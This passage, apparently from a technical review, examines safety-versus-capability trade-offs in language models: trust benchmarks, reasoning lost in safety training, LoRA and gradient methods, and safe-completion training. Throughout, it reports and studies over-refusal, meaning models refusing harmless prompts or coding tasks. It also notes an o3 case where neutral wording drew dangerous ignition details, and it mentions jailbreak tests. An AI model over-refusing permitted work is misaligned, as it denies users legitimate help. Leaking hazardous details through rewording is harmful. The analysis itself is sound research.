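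Less convincingly, *SSP-Bench* attributes low moderation scores to models refusing so often that they produce little text to assess. But Claude 3.5 Haiku refuses readily and scored 97% and 98% on the two moderation tests, while the five leading Qwen3.5 models scored between 29% and 48%. Qwen3.5 models often print their reasoning before they answer, and in the privacy test that reasoning repeated personal details that the final answer withheld. Moderation software might likewise react to harmful phrases in the reasoning. If so, the low scores reflect one model family's output format more than a general effect of refusing.

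### Composite trust scores

A composite score depends on its weights. When Deniz and colleagues reweighted the nine aiXamine scores for different uses, GPT-4o ranked first of 15 models for research and fourteenth for writing code. Across 10,000 random sets of weights, eight models ranked first at least once.

Composite scores can also hide a trade-off. *Unveiling Trust in Multimodal Large Language Models* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) tested 30 models that process both images and text, all now old. General ability had a correlation of 0.69 with overall trustworthiness. But most of the ten parts of the trust score were only weakly related, and training experiments on one model, LLaVA-1.5-7B, showed a trade-off. Training it on VLGuard, a safety dataset, raised its overall trust score from 48.5 to 67.4 but lowered its score for basic perception and reasoning from 54.1 to 48.0.

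Zhang and colleagues also tested something close to the "blunt refusal" explanation. They trained the model on 2,000 safety examples from either VLGuard, which consists mainly of refusals, or SPA-VL, which has fewer. In each case, they mixed in 5,000 ordinary examples and kept the training settings the same.

| Test | VLGuard, mostly refusals | SPA-VL, fewer refusals |
|---|---|---|
| Resisting attacks that combine images and text | 99.6 | 57.5 |
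| Identifying risks in pictures | 67.3 | 76.8 |

The model trained on VLGuard often began with "I'm sorry" even when a question carried little risk. This supports the idea that refusal examples cause over-refusal, and it is better evidence than a correlation because both datasets were used to train the same starting model. But the other dataset gave much weaker protection against attacks, so the experiment doesn't show that developers can avoid the loss just by using fewer refusal examples.

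Small and compressed language models show how a composite can reward a loss of ability. Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Trustworthiness of SLMs*, averaged scores for ethics, privacy, robustness and fairness. Quantisation, which stores a model's weights with fewer bits, usually changed the average little. Pruning, which sets some weights to zero, generally lowered it. In the most extreme case, Llama-3.1-8B changed as follows:

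| Score | Before pruning | After pruning |
|---|---|---|
| Ethics | 81.3 | 59.6 |
| Privacy | 49.2 | 42.2 |
| Robustness | 71.6 | 47.3 |
| Fairness | 36.0 | 72.0 |
| Average | 59.5 | 55.3 |

A correlation based on models like these would suggest that fairness conflicts with everything else. A more likely explanation is that the damaged model gave fewer of the definite answers that the fairness tests penalise, though Lin and colleagues don't examine the cause. The fairness score can also change which of two intact models ranks higher. Qwen2.5-1.5B averages 64.9 and Qwen2.5-7B averages 55.2, but without the fairness score the larger model leads by 64.1 to 62.6.

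### The fall in privacy from GPT-4o to GPT-5

Deniz and colleagues report that the aiXamine privacy score fell by 21.7 points between GPT-4o and "GPT-5", and that privacy often gets worse as models become more capable. The model they call "GPT-5" is GPT-5 mini, while GPT-4o is a full-size model, so the comparison doesn't show how the full-size GPT-5 would score. The privacy score is the average of four tests that Deniz and colleagues had already used in the first version of aiXamine in 2025.

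| Test | GPT-4o | GPT-5 mini | Effect on the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declining requests for personal details | 98.8 | 97.5 | −0.3 |
| Agreeing with people about privacy scenarios | 82.7 | 81.4 | −0.3 |
| Not reproducing Enron email addresses | 96.3 | 10.0 | −21.6 |
| Not reproducing personal details from court texts | 86.7 | 88.5 | +0.5 |

Without the Enron test, the two models score 89.4 and 89.1, so the reported fall in privacy reflects a large change in one behaviour rather than a general decline.

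Even that change is hard to interpret, because a correct address doesn't show whether the model memorised it or guessed it. The Enron emails have been public for many years, and someone who knows a company's address format can often guess an employee's address from their name. Prompts with five examples may make guessing easier. Claude 4.5 Haiku scored 91.5 without examples and 2.0 with them.

Other model families give mixed evidence. Deniz and colleagues compared seven pairs of older and newer models. Privacy scores fell in six pairs and rose slightly in the seventh, the Grok models. One of the falls was only 0.2 points, and another was between a small Llama 3.2 model and a much larger Llama 4 model of a different design. Deniz and colleagues conclude that greater capability doesn't have to reduce privacy, and they suggest that training methods and the choice of data cause the declines.

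The privacy test in *SSP-Bench* inserts invented personal details into legal and medical documents and gives the model six kinds of task to do with them. GPT-5 mini protected the details in 52.5% of cases and GPT-4o in 47.0%. GPT-5 mini revealed details in 93.4% of paraphrasing tasks but in none of the tasks written as database queries. The paraphrases may not be privacy failures, because the person asking has already supplied the document. Here too, almost all of the difference between the two models comes from one component, the indirect inference tasks, in which GPT-4o revealed details 52.6% of the time and GPT-5 mini 20.3%.

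## Reasoning ability lost in safety training

Comparisons of released models can't show what safety training does to any one of them. Studies of the safety tax instead test a single model before and after the training. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SAVeR²*, define the tax on reasoning as

tax = max(0, R_before − R_after),

where R is the model's score on harmless reasoning tasks. If a model falls from 60% to 52% on a maths test, the tax is 8 points. If it improves, the tax is zero.

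*Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (Latif, Dailey and colleagues, 2026) illustrates why comparing different models gives weaker evidence than switching reasoning on and off in the same model. The researchers tested two versions of OLMo 3, a 7-billion-parameter open model. On a set of harmful requests, the version trained to reason gave unsafe answers 7.6% of the time and the ordinary version 3.9%. Both started from the same base model, but their developers had used different data and objectives, so reasoning may not explain the gap. Qwen3 allows a cleaner test because users can switch its reasoning on and off without changing its weights. Switching it on raised the unsafe rate at all four sizes tested, for example from 31.7% to 40.8% at 1.7 billion parameters.

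The idea that alignment can weaken a model is older than reasoning models. In 2021, Askell and others studied whether aligned models are weaker than unaligned ones, a gap known as the "alignment tax". When OpenAI trained InstructGPT on human feedback, it limited the drop in ability by mixing in pretraining updates. In 2024, Lin and others reduced the tax by averaging a model's weights from before and after human-feedback training.

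### The loss in three reasoning models

Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Tax*, measured the loss in three 32-billion-parameter reasoning models that other developers had trained from the same Qwen model. They fine-tuned all of each model's weights on 1,000 harmful requests paired with safe responses, going through the data five times. They used two datasets: DirectRefusal, in which every response begins with the thought "I should not answer this question!" followed by a refusal, and SafeChain, in which the responses contain long reasoning before the answer.

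They measured reasoning with AIME 2024 (competition maths), GPQA (graduate-level science) and MATH-500 (harder school maths). They measured harmfulness as the share of 1,000 harmful prompts that received a harmful answer, according to a moderation model. These are the results, in percent, for s1.1-32B:

| Stage | AIME | GPQA | MATH-500 | Average | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reasoning training | 16.7 | 40.4 | 65.2 | 40.8 | 16.7 |
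| After reasoning training | 40.0 | 58.6 | 91.6 | 63.4 | 60.4 |
| Then trained on SafeChain | 30.0 | 51.5 | 87.4 | 56.3 | 30.8 |
| Then trained on DirectRefusal | 13.3 | 35.4 | 48.8 | 32.5 | 0.8 |

DirectRefusal made the model much safer, but its reasoning fell below the level it had before reasoning training. For the other two models, Huang and colleagues reported GPQA scores:

| Model | GPQA: before / SafeChain / DirectRefusal | Harmful answers: before / SafeChain / DirectRefusal |
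|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 55.6 / 54.5 / 40.4 | 50.7 / 42.1 / 6.3 |
| LIMO-32B | 49.5 / 41.4 / 34.8 | 29.5 / 30.5 / 1.2 |

Huang and colleagues concluded that the trade-off seemed unavoidable when safety training follows reasoning training. But SafeChain lowered LIMO's GPQA score by 8 points without making the model any safer, so that loss can't be the result of a trade-off with safety.

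Some of the smaller losses may be noise. AIME has 30 problems, so the fall from 40% to 30% is a difference of three problems. With GPQA's 198 questions, two scores near 50% can differ by about 10 points through sampling alone. The margin is probably smaller here because both versions answered the same questions. Sampling could still explain the SafeChain losses, but it can't explain a fall of 23 points after DirectRefusal.

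The harm score is also imperfect. In one published example, a user asked what the "f word" is in Spanish. The moderation model labeled both the correct answer and the SafeChain-trained model's incorrect reply that no such word exists as harmful.

A later repetition shows that the size of the tax is uncertain. In *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models*, Xie, Huang and colleagues (2026) also trained s1.1-32B on DirectRefusal, apparently with the same settings. Their trained model also scored 35.4% on GPQA, but it scored 74.4% on MATH-500 instead of 48.8%. The tax on MATH-500 was therefore 18 points in their study and 43 in the first. Even before safety training, the same model had solved 12 AIME problems in the first study and 8 in theirs. Xie and colleagues capped each response at 5,000 tokens and used GPT-4o mini to mark it, so differences in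 testing may account for much of the gap between the studies.

### Refusals that count as wrong answers

A model that refuses a maths problem gets no marks for it, even if it could have solved it. Xue and Mirzasoleiman (2025), in *LoRA is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs*, noticed this problem in coding tests. Standard testing software began each model's reply with a sentence announcing a Python script, which prompted the model to write code. Without that sentence, models that had gone through full safety training often refused the task.

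This may explain why early results conflicted. SafeChain reported that safety training improved some reasoning scores, while Huang and colleagues found losses. Xue and Mirzasoleiman suspect that the added sentence helped the safety-trained model by preventing refusals, and hurt the original model by making it skip its reasoning. If so, the safety-trained models could still write code but often didn't try. None of the main results separates refusals from failed attempts, so they don't show how much ability the training removed.

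### Examples in a foreign style

Safety examples usually come from another model or from people, so their style differs from that of the model being trained. Xie and colleagues suspected that learning this different style causes most of the loss in reasoning ability. In February 2026 they reported a test on s1.1-7B, a smaller relative of s1.1-32B. They had the model restate the reasoning and answer in each example in its own words, but kept the original if the restatement ran too long or commented on the task instead of doing it. They then trained one copy of the model on the original examples and another on the rewritten set, with the same settings.

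Before safety training, the model averaged 57.8% on four reasoning tests and gave safe answers to 38.3% of prompts on three safety tests.

| Safety data | Reasoning: original / rewritten | Safe answers: original / rewritten |
|---|---|---|
| DirectRefusal | 18.5% / 48.7% | 99.5% / 96.3% |
| R1-ACT | 21.1% / 42.3% | 98.4% / 98.4% |
| STAR-1 | 40.7% / 44.1% | 98.4% / 98.1% |

R1-ACT gives the best evidence because the version trained on rewritten data had twice the reasoning score of the other version and the same average safety. However, both R1-ACT models still gave harmful answers to about 40% of prompts on a fourth safety test. Some of the reasoning recovered with DirectRefusal may have come from making the model less safe. Using the rewritten data lowered its share of safe answers from 98.8% to 91.2% on WildJailbreak, a test that disguises harmful requests.

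Rewriting also changes more than style. In DirectRefusal, it replaces a fixed one-line thought, so the improvement could come from no longer training the model to cut its reasoning short. Rewriting STAR-1 recovered only 3.4 points, which fits this explanation because its examples already contain careful reasoning. However, Xie and colleagues cite a study by Zhang and others in which shorter safety reasoning gave a better balance. A clearer test would vary length and style separately.

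The loss in accuracy also depends on the amount of safety data. With original DirectRefusal examples, accuracy fell from 56.6% after training on 100 examples to 16.4% after training on 600. But ten examples raised the share of safe answers from 38.3% to 89.3%, and the full 1,000 raised it only to 99.5%. A developer who used fewer examples would probably avoid much of the accuracy loss and keep most of the safety gain.

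A second experiment fixed the number of examples at 600 and varied the share that the model had rewritten. Accuracy rose from 29.0% with none rewritten to 66.4% with all rewritten. But in the first experiment, 600 original examples had given 16.4%, not 29.0%. If both figures come from the same test, apparently identical training produced results 12.6 points apart, which is more than the improvement on STAR-1.

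The reasoning scores may be unreliable. On MMLU-Pro, a broad knowledge test, s1.1-7B scored 28.7% before safety training, half the 57.4% scored by an ordinary Qwen model of the same size. The 5,000-token cap may have cut off long reasoning before s1.1-7B reached an answer.

### Large changes to the weights

Full fine-tuning can alter every weight in a model, including those that reasoning depends on. Xue and Mirzasoleiman tested whether smaller changes would do less damage. They used LoRA, which freezes each weight matrix W and trains only a small addition:

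W′ = W + (α/r)BA,

where B has r columns, A has r rows, and α sets the size of the change. The rank r limits how many independent directions the change can take. For a matrix of 4,000 by 4,000 weights, full fine-tuning adjusts 16 million numbers, while LoRA with r = 1 adjusts 8,000.

They trained three reasoning models, with 7, 8 and 14 billion parameters, on DirectRefusal. LoRA made them about as safe as full fine-tuning did and kept reasoning close to its original level on maths, science and coding tests. Small losses remained, for example in coding for the largest model. Both methods used the same training data, so short refusals in a foreign style don't by themselves force a large loss of reasoning ability. The comparison slightly favours LoRA because they plotted ten training stages for it and five for full fine-tuning, which gave LoRA more chances to produce a good result.

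Their mathematical account uses a linear model that has learned one task and then trains on another. Under their assumptions, full fine-tuning makes the error on the old task at least C, the error from always predicting zero. With LoRA, if r is large enough to learn the new task, the error on the old task is at most about

C × (r − r_needed)/D,

where r_needed is the rank that the new task requires and D measures how many directions the old skill is spread over. Suppose safety needs one direction and LoRA uses four. The error is then at most 3% of C if D is 100, but could reach 60% of C if D is 5.

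LoRA should therefore protect complex skills better than simple ones. When the researchers tried it on a 1.5-billion-parameter model without reasoning training, it no longer balanced safety and ability well. That fits the prediction, but the model's small size could also be the reason.

Another experiment shows why reasoning should be compared only between equally safe models. When Xie and colleagues trained s1.1-7B on the original DirectRefusal data with a compressed form of LoRA, reasoning stayed at 58.0% and safety at 38.3%, so the training had apparently changed almost nothing. With rewritten data, the same method reached 59.2% on reasoning and 98.7% on safety. On these tests, the model became much safer with no measurable loss of reasoning ability.

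### Forgetting and conflicting updates

Neural networks often lose old skills when they train on something new. *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) suggests that this forgetting explains part of the ability lost in safety training. Its method computes gradients on two small sets of ordinary examples, one for helpfulness and one for truthfulness, to find the directions in which changing the weights would most affect those abilities. It then removes those directions from the safety gradient to try to prevent the forgetting. If the safety gradient is (3, 4) and ability depends on the first coordinate, the model trains on (0, 4). The protected directions shift as the weights change, so the method recalculates them every few steps.

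The researchers tested Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an ordinary chat model, with 10,000 safety examples. StrongReject measures safety on harmful requests, IFEval measures how well a model follows instructions, and SimpleQA consists of short factual questions.

| Version | StrongReject | GPQA | MMLU | IFEval | SimpleQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before safety training | 44.8 | 34.2 | 73.5 | 64.3 | 3.3 |
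| Ordinary safety training | 90.5 | 34.2 | 72.0 | 57.3 | 0.8 |
| With LoRA | 95.5 | 32.8 | 71.5 | 51.4 | 0.7 |
| With 10,000 general examples | 70.4 | 23.6 | 69.9 | 53.4 | 3.5 |
| Weights averaged with the original | 66.7 | 34.0 | 72.6 | 61.7 | 2.2 |
| With projected updates | 87.4 | 34.7 | 73.2 | 63.0 | 3.6 |

Ordinary safety training didn't lower the score on GPQA, a set of science questions, but it lowered the IFEval score by 7 points and the score on AdvGLUE, a test of robustness, by 8. A study that used only science questions would have found no loss. The experiments on reasoning models described above used neither IFEval nor AdvGLUE.

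Forgetting may not fully explain the loss. Including general examples in safety training, which should prevent forgetting, restored the SimpleQA score but lowered the GPQA and IFEval scores, although a different choice of examples might have worked better. Averaging the weights preserved more ability but lost about half of the safety gain. Projection recovered most of the IFEval loss but left safety 3 points lower than ordinary training did.

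Projection did better with preference training, in which a model learns from pairs of better and worse answers. Compared with ordinary preference training, it raised the StrongReject score from 63.6 to 72.6 and left IFEval at about 63. On Llama-3.1-8B, it raised IFEval from 41.2 to 63.8 but lowered StrongReject from 97.7 to 85.9, so part of the IFEval gain could reflect weaker safety training.

The overall score in *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* is less informative than the separate results because it averages the percentage change on ten tests, so a test with very low scores can dominate the average. In the comparison above, projection scored 39.1 overall and ordinary training scored 33.9. Without SimpleQA, on which neither model reached 4%, ordinary training would lead by 46.2 to 42.5.

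### Rewards for safety and reasoning

Huang et al. and Xie et al. tested only supervised training, in which a model imitates examples. *SAVeR²* uses reinforcement learning, in which the model writes its own responses and training makes those with high rewards more likely. GPT-4o scores each response to a harmful request on whether the reasoning assesses the danger, whether any part is harmful, whether the reasoning and answer agree, and whether the answer offers useful advice. The training also includes maths and coding problems.

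The researchers call all these rewards "verifiable". *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) reserves that word for rewards computed by a simple fixed rule, without a large model. Rewards from checking a maths answer or running a program meet that definition, but GPT-4o's safety scores don't.

SAVeR² also projects its updates, but only when they conflict. With g_s for the safety gradient and g_r for the reasoning gradient, it trains on

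g_s − [min(0, g_s · g_r)/‖g_r‖²] g_r.

If the reasoning gradient g_r is (1, 0) and the safety gradient g_s is (−1, 2), the method changes g_s to (0, 2). If g_s is (1, 2), the two gradients have the same sign in the first coordinate, so the method leaves g_s unchanged. This protects reasoning only approximately because it ignores curvature, which matters over larger steps.

The table compares SAVeR² with supervised training on STAR-1, using models distilled from DeepSeek-R1. The safety figure is the average of eight scores, and the ability figure is the average of five tests of maths, coding and knowledge. The published safety average for the original 14B model is 65.8, but its eight scores average 60.8.

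| Model size | Safety: original / STAR-1 / SAVeR² | Ability: original / STAR-1 / SAVeR² |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 31.0 / 78.2 / 82.7 | 45.9 / 43.5 / 47.4 |
| 7B | 44.0 / 82.8 / 92.8 | 65.5 / 61.5 / 64.8 |
| 14B | 60.8 / 87.2 / 94.3 | 73.3 / 68.7 / 73.8 |

SAVeR² had better safety and ability averages than STAR-1 at every size, so weaker safety can't explain its advantage in ability. Its ability average was also within a point of the original model's, or higher. Some losses don't show in the averages. At 7B, the score on LiveCodeBench, a coding test, fell from 39.8% to 33.7%. At 14B, the knowledge score fell by 3 points while coding improved.

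The maths and coding practice makes the absence of a tax hard to interpret. If this practice alone would have raised ability by 3 points and safety training then took 3 away, the before-and-after comparison would show no tax. In deriving their method, Sun, Liu and colleagues measure the tax of each step against an update on reasoning alone, which is the right comparison, but their main results don't include a model trained on reasoning alone.

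The experiments also don't establish how much the projection itself contributed. Without it, the 7B model's score fell from 93.1% to 90.6% on MATH-500 and from 33.7% to 32.5% on LiveCodeBench, differences small enough to be sampling error. The ability tests miss a clear drawback, an increase in refusals of harmless prompts. The 7B safety scores in the table match those of a version that refused 47.7% of harmless prompts designed to look harmful, up from 4.7% before training. Adding harmless examples cut the refusal rate to 22.3%.

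The researchers also applied the method to the full 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1. On a test that examines both reasoning and answers, the share of safe answers rose from 94.6% to 98.8%, and the share of responses whose reasoning correctly identified the risks rose from 38.0% to 73.0%. MMLU fell from 86.6% to 85.3%. That suggests a small loss of ability at this scale, but one knowledge test is weak evidence about maths or coding.

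Latif and colleagues used far fewer examples, with only 30 training prompts. Their method makes random changes to the weights, favours those with higher safety rewards, and pulls the model back towards its starting point. It reduced unsafe output from VibeThinker-3B, a small reasoning model, and largely preserved its maths accuracy. The same Claude model scored the responses during training and in the final test, so some of the safety gain may be specific to how that model scores responses.

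### Safety data in pretraining and methods without training

Developers can also add safety data before a model has learned most of its skills. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch. In one version, about 1% of the text was synthetic documents in which AI systems behave well in high-stakes situations. The researchers then asked the models to choose between two actions in scenarios about deception, power-seeking and similar risks. The extra documents reduced harmful choices from 45% to 9%, and from 40% to 6% on questions from sources the documents had not covered.

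After the same later training, models averaged 49% on seven ability tests without the documents, 45% with them present throughout pretraining, and 47% with them added only near the end. With the documents present throughout, scores fell by 11 points on easy science questions and on questions about everyday physical situations, but stayed level on following instructions. Each run took about 20,000 H100 GPU-hours, too many for Tice and colleagues to repeat runs and measure how much scores vary by chance. Their safety test also measures something different from refusing harmful requests, so their 2-to-4-point loss isn't directly comparable with the losses described above.

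Methods that need no training can also have drawbacks. *A Systematic Study of Training-Free Methods for Trustworthy Large Language Models* (Si, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested eight of them on four models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. Safety instructions in the prompt tended to reduce unsafe answers, but could make models less truthful, more biased and more likely to refuse harmless requests. Methods that altered a model's internal signals or weights improved truthfulness and reduced bias, but often lowered general usefulness. Adjusting word choice during output had little effect on usefulness and improved safety only modestly. Forgetting can't explain the drawbacks of a safety prompt, because the prompt doesn't change the weights and the developer can undo its effects by removing it.

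## Training for safety and helpfulness together

Adding safety training to a finished model can reduce its reasoning ability, so developers also try to train for safety and helpfulness at the same time. If the two still conflict, the cause may be the goals themselves, the models that score them, or the way training combines them.

### What a weighted sum can miss

The usual combination is scalarisation with a weighted sum. If a response scores s for safety and h for helpfulness, its reward is ws + (1 − w)h. Suppose a model can answer a certain kind of request in only three ways, with these invented scores:

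| Answer | Safety | Helpfulness | Reward, w = 0.3 | w = 0.5 | w = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 90 | 30 | 48 | 60 | 72 |
| Balanced | 55 | 55 | 55 | 55 | 55 |
| Permissive | 30 | 90 | 72 | 60 | 48 |

Neither of the other answers dominates the balanced answer, so the balanced answer is on the Pareto frontier. But at every weight, at least one of the others has a weighted reward of 60 or more, which is higher than the balanced answer's, so a researcher who tried every weight would see only the two extremes.

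A model that gave the cautious answer half the time and the permissive answer the other half would average 60 on both scores, which beats the balanced answer. Each user would still get one of the two extreme answers, though. Lee, Cho and Park (2026), in *Which Preferences to Train On?*, note that weighted sums can reach the whole frontier if models can be mixed freely in this way, but that this is an idealisation for any single model. Even when weighted sums can reach the whole frontier, evenly spaced weights can produce very unevenly spaced points on it.

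### Combining gradients

Other methods combine the objectives' gradients at each training step. Suppose a model has two parameters, with a safety gradient of (1, 0) and a helpfulness gradient of (−0.5, 1). A step along either gradient makes the other objective worse. The table shows how fast each objective changes under three combinations.

| Combination | Direction of the step | Safety | Helpfulness |
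|---|---|---|---|
| 20% safety, 80% helpfulness | (−0.20, 0.80) | −0.20 | +0.90 |
| Equal weights | (0.25, 0.50) | +0.25 | +0.38 |
| Shortest weighted average | (0.31, 0.46) | +0.31 | +0.31 |

The last row is the multiple-gradient descent algorithm (MGDA), which Désidéri published in 2012. It uses the shortest weighted average of the gradients as its step. If any small step can improve every objective, a small step in this direction will. Equal weights also work in this example, but they can fail when one gradient is much longer than the other. If the helpfulness gradient were (−5, 10), equal weights would give (−2, 5) and make the model less safe.

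In that case, MGDA gives safety 96% of the weight, so both objectives improve at the same rate, 0.74. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) object in *Gradient-Adaptive Policy Optimization* that this holds back the objective with more room to improve. Their method, GAPO, first rescales the gradients, to equal length in its simplest version. In the example, safety would then improve at a rate of 0.28 and helpfulness at 3.09.

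### Why a stationary point is not a proven limit

MGDA stops when the shortest weighted average of the gradients is zero. The model is then at a Pareto stationary point, where no small change improves every objective. Every point on the Pareto frontier of a smooth problem is Pareto stationary, but points far from the frontier can be too, and a large change to the parameters might still make the model both safer and more helpful. A model that refuses everything may already have the highest possible safety score. Its safety gradient is then zero, which makes it Pareto stationary even if an equally safe model could answer harmless requests.

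Papers on these methods sometimes blur the difference between a stationary point and a point on the frontier. In *Pareto Multi-Objective Alignment for Language Models*, He and Maghsudi (2025) describe a stationary point as one where no objective can improve without harming another. That is the definition of a point on the frontier, but their proof establishes only stationarity, which is a weaker condition.

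The PAMA method reduces computation by not calculating a separate gradient for each objective. It uses a response's advantage on each objective, which is how much better the response scored than expected, and treats negative advantages as zero. For a single response, the formula keeps only the smallest advantage. A response that is 0.2 better than expected on safety and 0.9 better on helpfulness counts as 0.2, and one that is worse than expected on either counts as zero. The convergence proof treats the model's output as a single probability. Under that simplification, all the gradients point the same way, so the proof doesn't cover the conflicts that the method is meant to resolve.

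### Conflict before training

Researchers can check whether two objectives conflict before they train a model on either. Multi-objective training usually relies on reward models, which are separate models that each score responses for one quality. Lee and colleagues took pairs of responses from a LLaMA-2-7B model that they had not yet optimised for any of these qualities, and counted how often two reward models ranked a pair in the same order. If the two models' scores were unrelated, they would agree on 50% of pairs.

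| Prompts | Qualities scored | Agreement | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF (chat) | Harmlessness and helpfulness | 26.0% | −0.65 |
| BeaverTails (mostly harmful requests) | Harmlessness and helpfulness | 26.1% | −0.66 |
| BeaverTails | Humour and helpfulness | 35.6% | −0.43 |
| HH-RLHF | Humour and helpfulness | 38.3% | −0.35 |
| Reddit posts to summarise | Quality and faithfulness | 43.6% | −0.19 |

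The harmlessness and helpfulness scorers disagreed on about three-quarters of pairs, so training for one will tend to lower the other. The summary scorers were nearly independent. When Lee and colleagues replaced the quality scorer with another that agreed with the faithfulness scorer 43.8% of the time, their method produced almost the same summaries regardless of how the scorers were weighted. Even models trained separately for each weighting differed only slightly. A very short trade-off curve can therefore mean that the objectives barely conflict, rather than that the method failed.

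A trade-off may be avoidable even when agreement is low. In the 26% of pairs where the scorers agreed, one response scored higher on both helpfulness and harmlessness, and training could favour such responses. The scorers can also be wrong. The harmlessness scorer rewarded models for refusing innocent questions, such as one about the health benefits of yogurt, while a different harmlessness scorer penalised the same refusals. Part of the conflict measured on HH-RLHF is therefore an artifact of the scorer.

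### A trade-off among trained agents

*Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents* (Plaut, 2026) found a strong trade-off between safety and helpfulness after training, even though the training data showed almost none. The study used ToolEmu, a set of 144 tasks in which one language model acts as the agent, another simulates the tools' responses, and a third scores the agent from 0 to 3 for safety and for helpfulness. Most of the requests are legitimate but risky. In one, a user asks the agent to increase a patient's metformin dose without specifying the amount. Qwen 2.5 7B guessed 1,500 mg twice a day, scoring 1 for safety and 3 for helpfulness. After safety training, it asked for the dose and scored 3 for safety and 2 for helpfulness.

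Plaut ran 27 models on every task and collected 3,888 records of their behaviour. He paired better records with worse ones, with a difference of at least two points on safety, helpfulness or the average of the two. He then trained four open models, with 7 to 14 billion parameters, by direct preference optimisation (DPO), which makes the better record in each pair more likely relative to the worse one. All training used LoRA, the method of small weight changes described earlier.

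Each model was trained in five ways: for safety only, helpfulness only, safety then helpfulness, helpfulness then safety, and the average of both. Half of the tasks were used for training and half for testing, with three random splits. Two judges rated the records, and each judge tested only the models trained on the other's ratings.

Higher safety went with lower helpfulness, and the results fell close to a single line. Changes in safety from the starting models accounted for 77% of the variation in changes in helpfulness (R² = 0.77). Training on the average of the two scores gave a result on the same line, so it did not improve the trade-off.

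The order of training also mattered. Plaut measured how much of the difference between the safety-only and helpfulness-only models remained after a second stage of training. On average, 84% of the safety gain remained after later helpfulness training, but at most 11% of the helpfulness gain remained after later safety training. Earlier studies had found safety more fragile. Plaut cites *SafeSearch* (2025), which found that training search agents to be helpful made them less safe even without adversarial data. He can't rule out that his helpfulness training was ineffective. The four models already averaged between 1.8 and 2.7 out of 3 for helpfulness, so they had limited room to improve.

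Several findings suggest that the trade-off line reflects weak optimisation more than a limit of the tasks. Safety and helpfulness were almost uncorrelated across the training records (R² = 0.01), so safer behaviour was not generally less helpful. Some agents also did well on both. One judge gave GPT-5 2.62 for safety and 2.49 for helpfulness, compared with 1.39 and 2.25 for Llama 3.1 8B. The best strategies were also simple, such as looking up the relevant facts and then offering the user clear options.

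The joint training also used fewer pairs, with 2,093 from one judge and 3,580 from the other, compared with more than 10,000 for each single objective, although Plaut partly compensated by making three passes through the data instead of one. The rule for choosing pairs may have mattered even more. An outright refusal typically scores 3 for safety and 0 for helpfulness, an average of 1.5, and a reckless success has the same average with the scores reversed. The best possible average is 3, only 1.5 points higher, but a joint pair needed a gap of two points, so neither behaviour could appear in one. The joint training therefore never directly compared either behaviour with a safe and helpful strategy.

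The evidence for weak optimisation is inconclusive. The records came from models of very different ability, and differences in capability can hide a conflict, as they can in comparisons of finished models. Small models may also be unable to carry out some of GPT-5's strategies. Plaut leaves open whether the cause is DPO, too little data or a real conflict. He tested only this basic method on one benchmark, so the line doesn't show what better training could achieve.

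### Safe-completion training

OpenAI changed the reward itself when it trained GPT-5. In refusal training, a model learns either to comply fully or to refuse, depending on what the user seems to intend. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, show how this can fail. OpenAI's earlier model o3 gave full technical details when asked a neutrally worded question about igniting a pyrotechnic material, but refused when a second prompt asked for the same information in slightly more suspicious words.

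Safe-completion training judges the response instead of the request. Two reward models each score the response from 0 to 1. One scores safety, with larger deductions for more serious violations of OpenAI's policy. The other scores helpfulness and gives credit either for doing the task or for explaining a refusal and offering useful alternatives. The reward is the product of the two scores. The invented scores below compare this product with a weighted sum in which safety counts for 30%.

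| Response to a risky request | Safety | Helpfulness | Product | Weighted sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full dangerous details | 0 | 1.0 | 0 | 0.70 |
| General information and safer alternatives | 1 | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.65 |
| Flat refusal | 1 | 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.37 |

If the reward is the product of the safety and helpfulness scores, an answer with a safety score of zero earns nothing, however helpful it is, and a flat refusal earns little. A product can also rank a compromise highest when no weighted sum would. In the earlier example with three answers, the balanced one has the highest product, 0.30 compared with 0.27 for each of the others.

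OpenAI trained and compared two versions of a model similar to o4-mini that were meant to differ only in their safety training. It also compared o3 with GPT-5 Thinking, which differ in many other ways. In the main test, another language model graded four responses to each of about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT users.

In the controlled experiment, safe-completion training made responses safer on dual-use prompts, which have both legitimate and harmful uses. Safety stayed about the same on harmless and malicious prompts, apart from a small decline on malicious requests about illicit behaviour. On a four-point scale, helpfulness rose slightly for harmless and dual-use prompts and by more than one point for malicious ones. GPT-5 Thinking was safer than o3 by 9 percentage points on dual-use prompts and 10 on malicious ones, and was also more helpful.

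In a separate human evaluation, three to five reviewers judged each pair of responses to 2,000 prompts about illicit behaviour. They used their own idea of safety because OpenAI didn't show them its policy.

| Measure | Refusal training | Safe-completion | o3 | GPT-5 Thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responses rated safe | 87% | 90% | 85% | 90% |
| Judged more helpful than the other | 30% | 53% | 32% | 56% |

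The controlled experiment is good evidence that refusal training had left room for improvement, because a different reward produced more helpful responses with about the same or better safety. The size of the gain is less certain. The automatic helpfulness score covers only safe responses, so the two models' averages may come from different sets of responses. The score also gives 1 to a flat refusal, 2 to a response with safety advice and 3 to one with useful alternatives. The large gain on malicious prompts therefore mostly means the model replaced flat refusals with the kind of response its training rewarded.

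OpenAI had also relaxed its policy on illicit behaviour to allow general information that would not materially help someone do harm. If it trained the refusal model under the old policy, some of the gain came from the new rules rather than the new reward. OpenAI ran the whole evaluation using its own policy, graders and private user prompts, so outsiders can't repeat it. The human ratings reduce this concern but don't remove it, because OpenAI also chose the prompts and designed the questions.

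### Gains over weighted sums and other baselines

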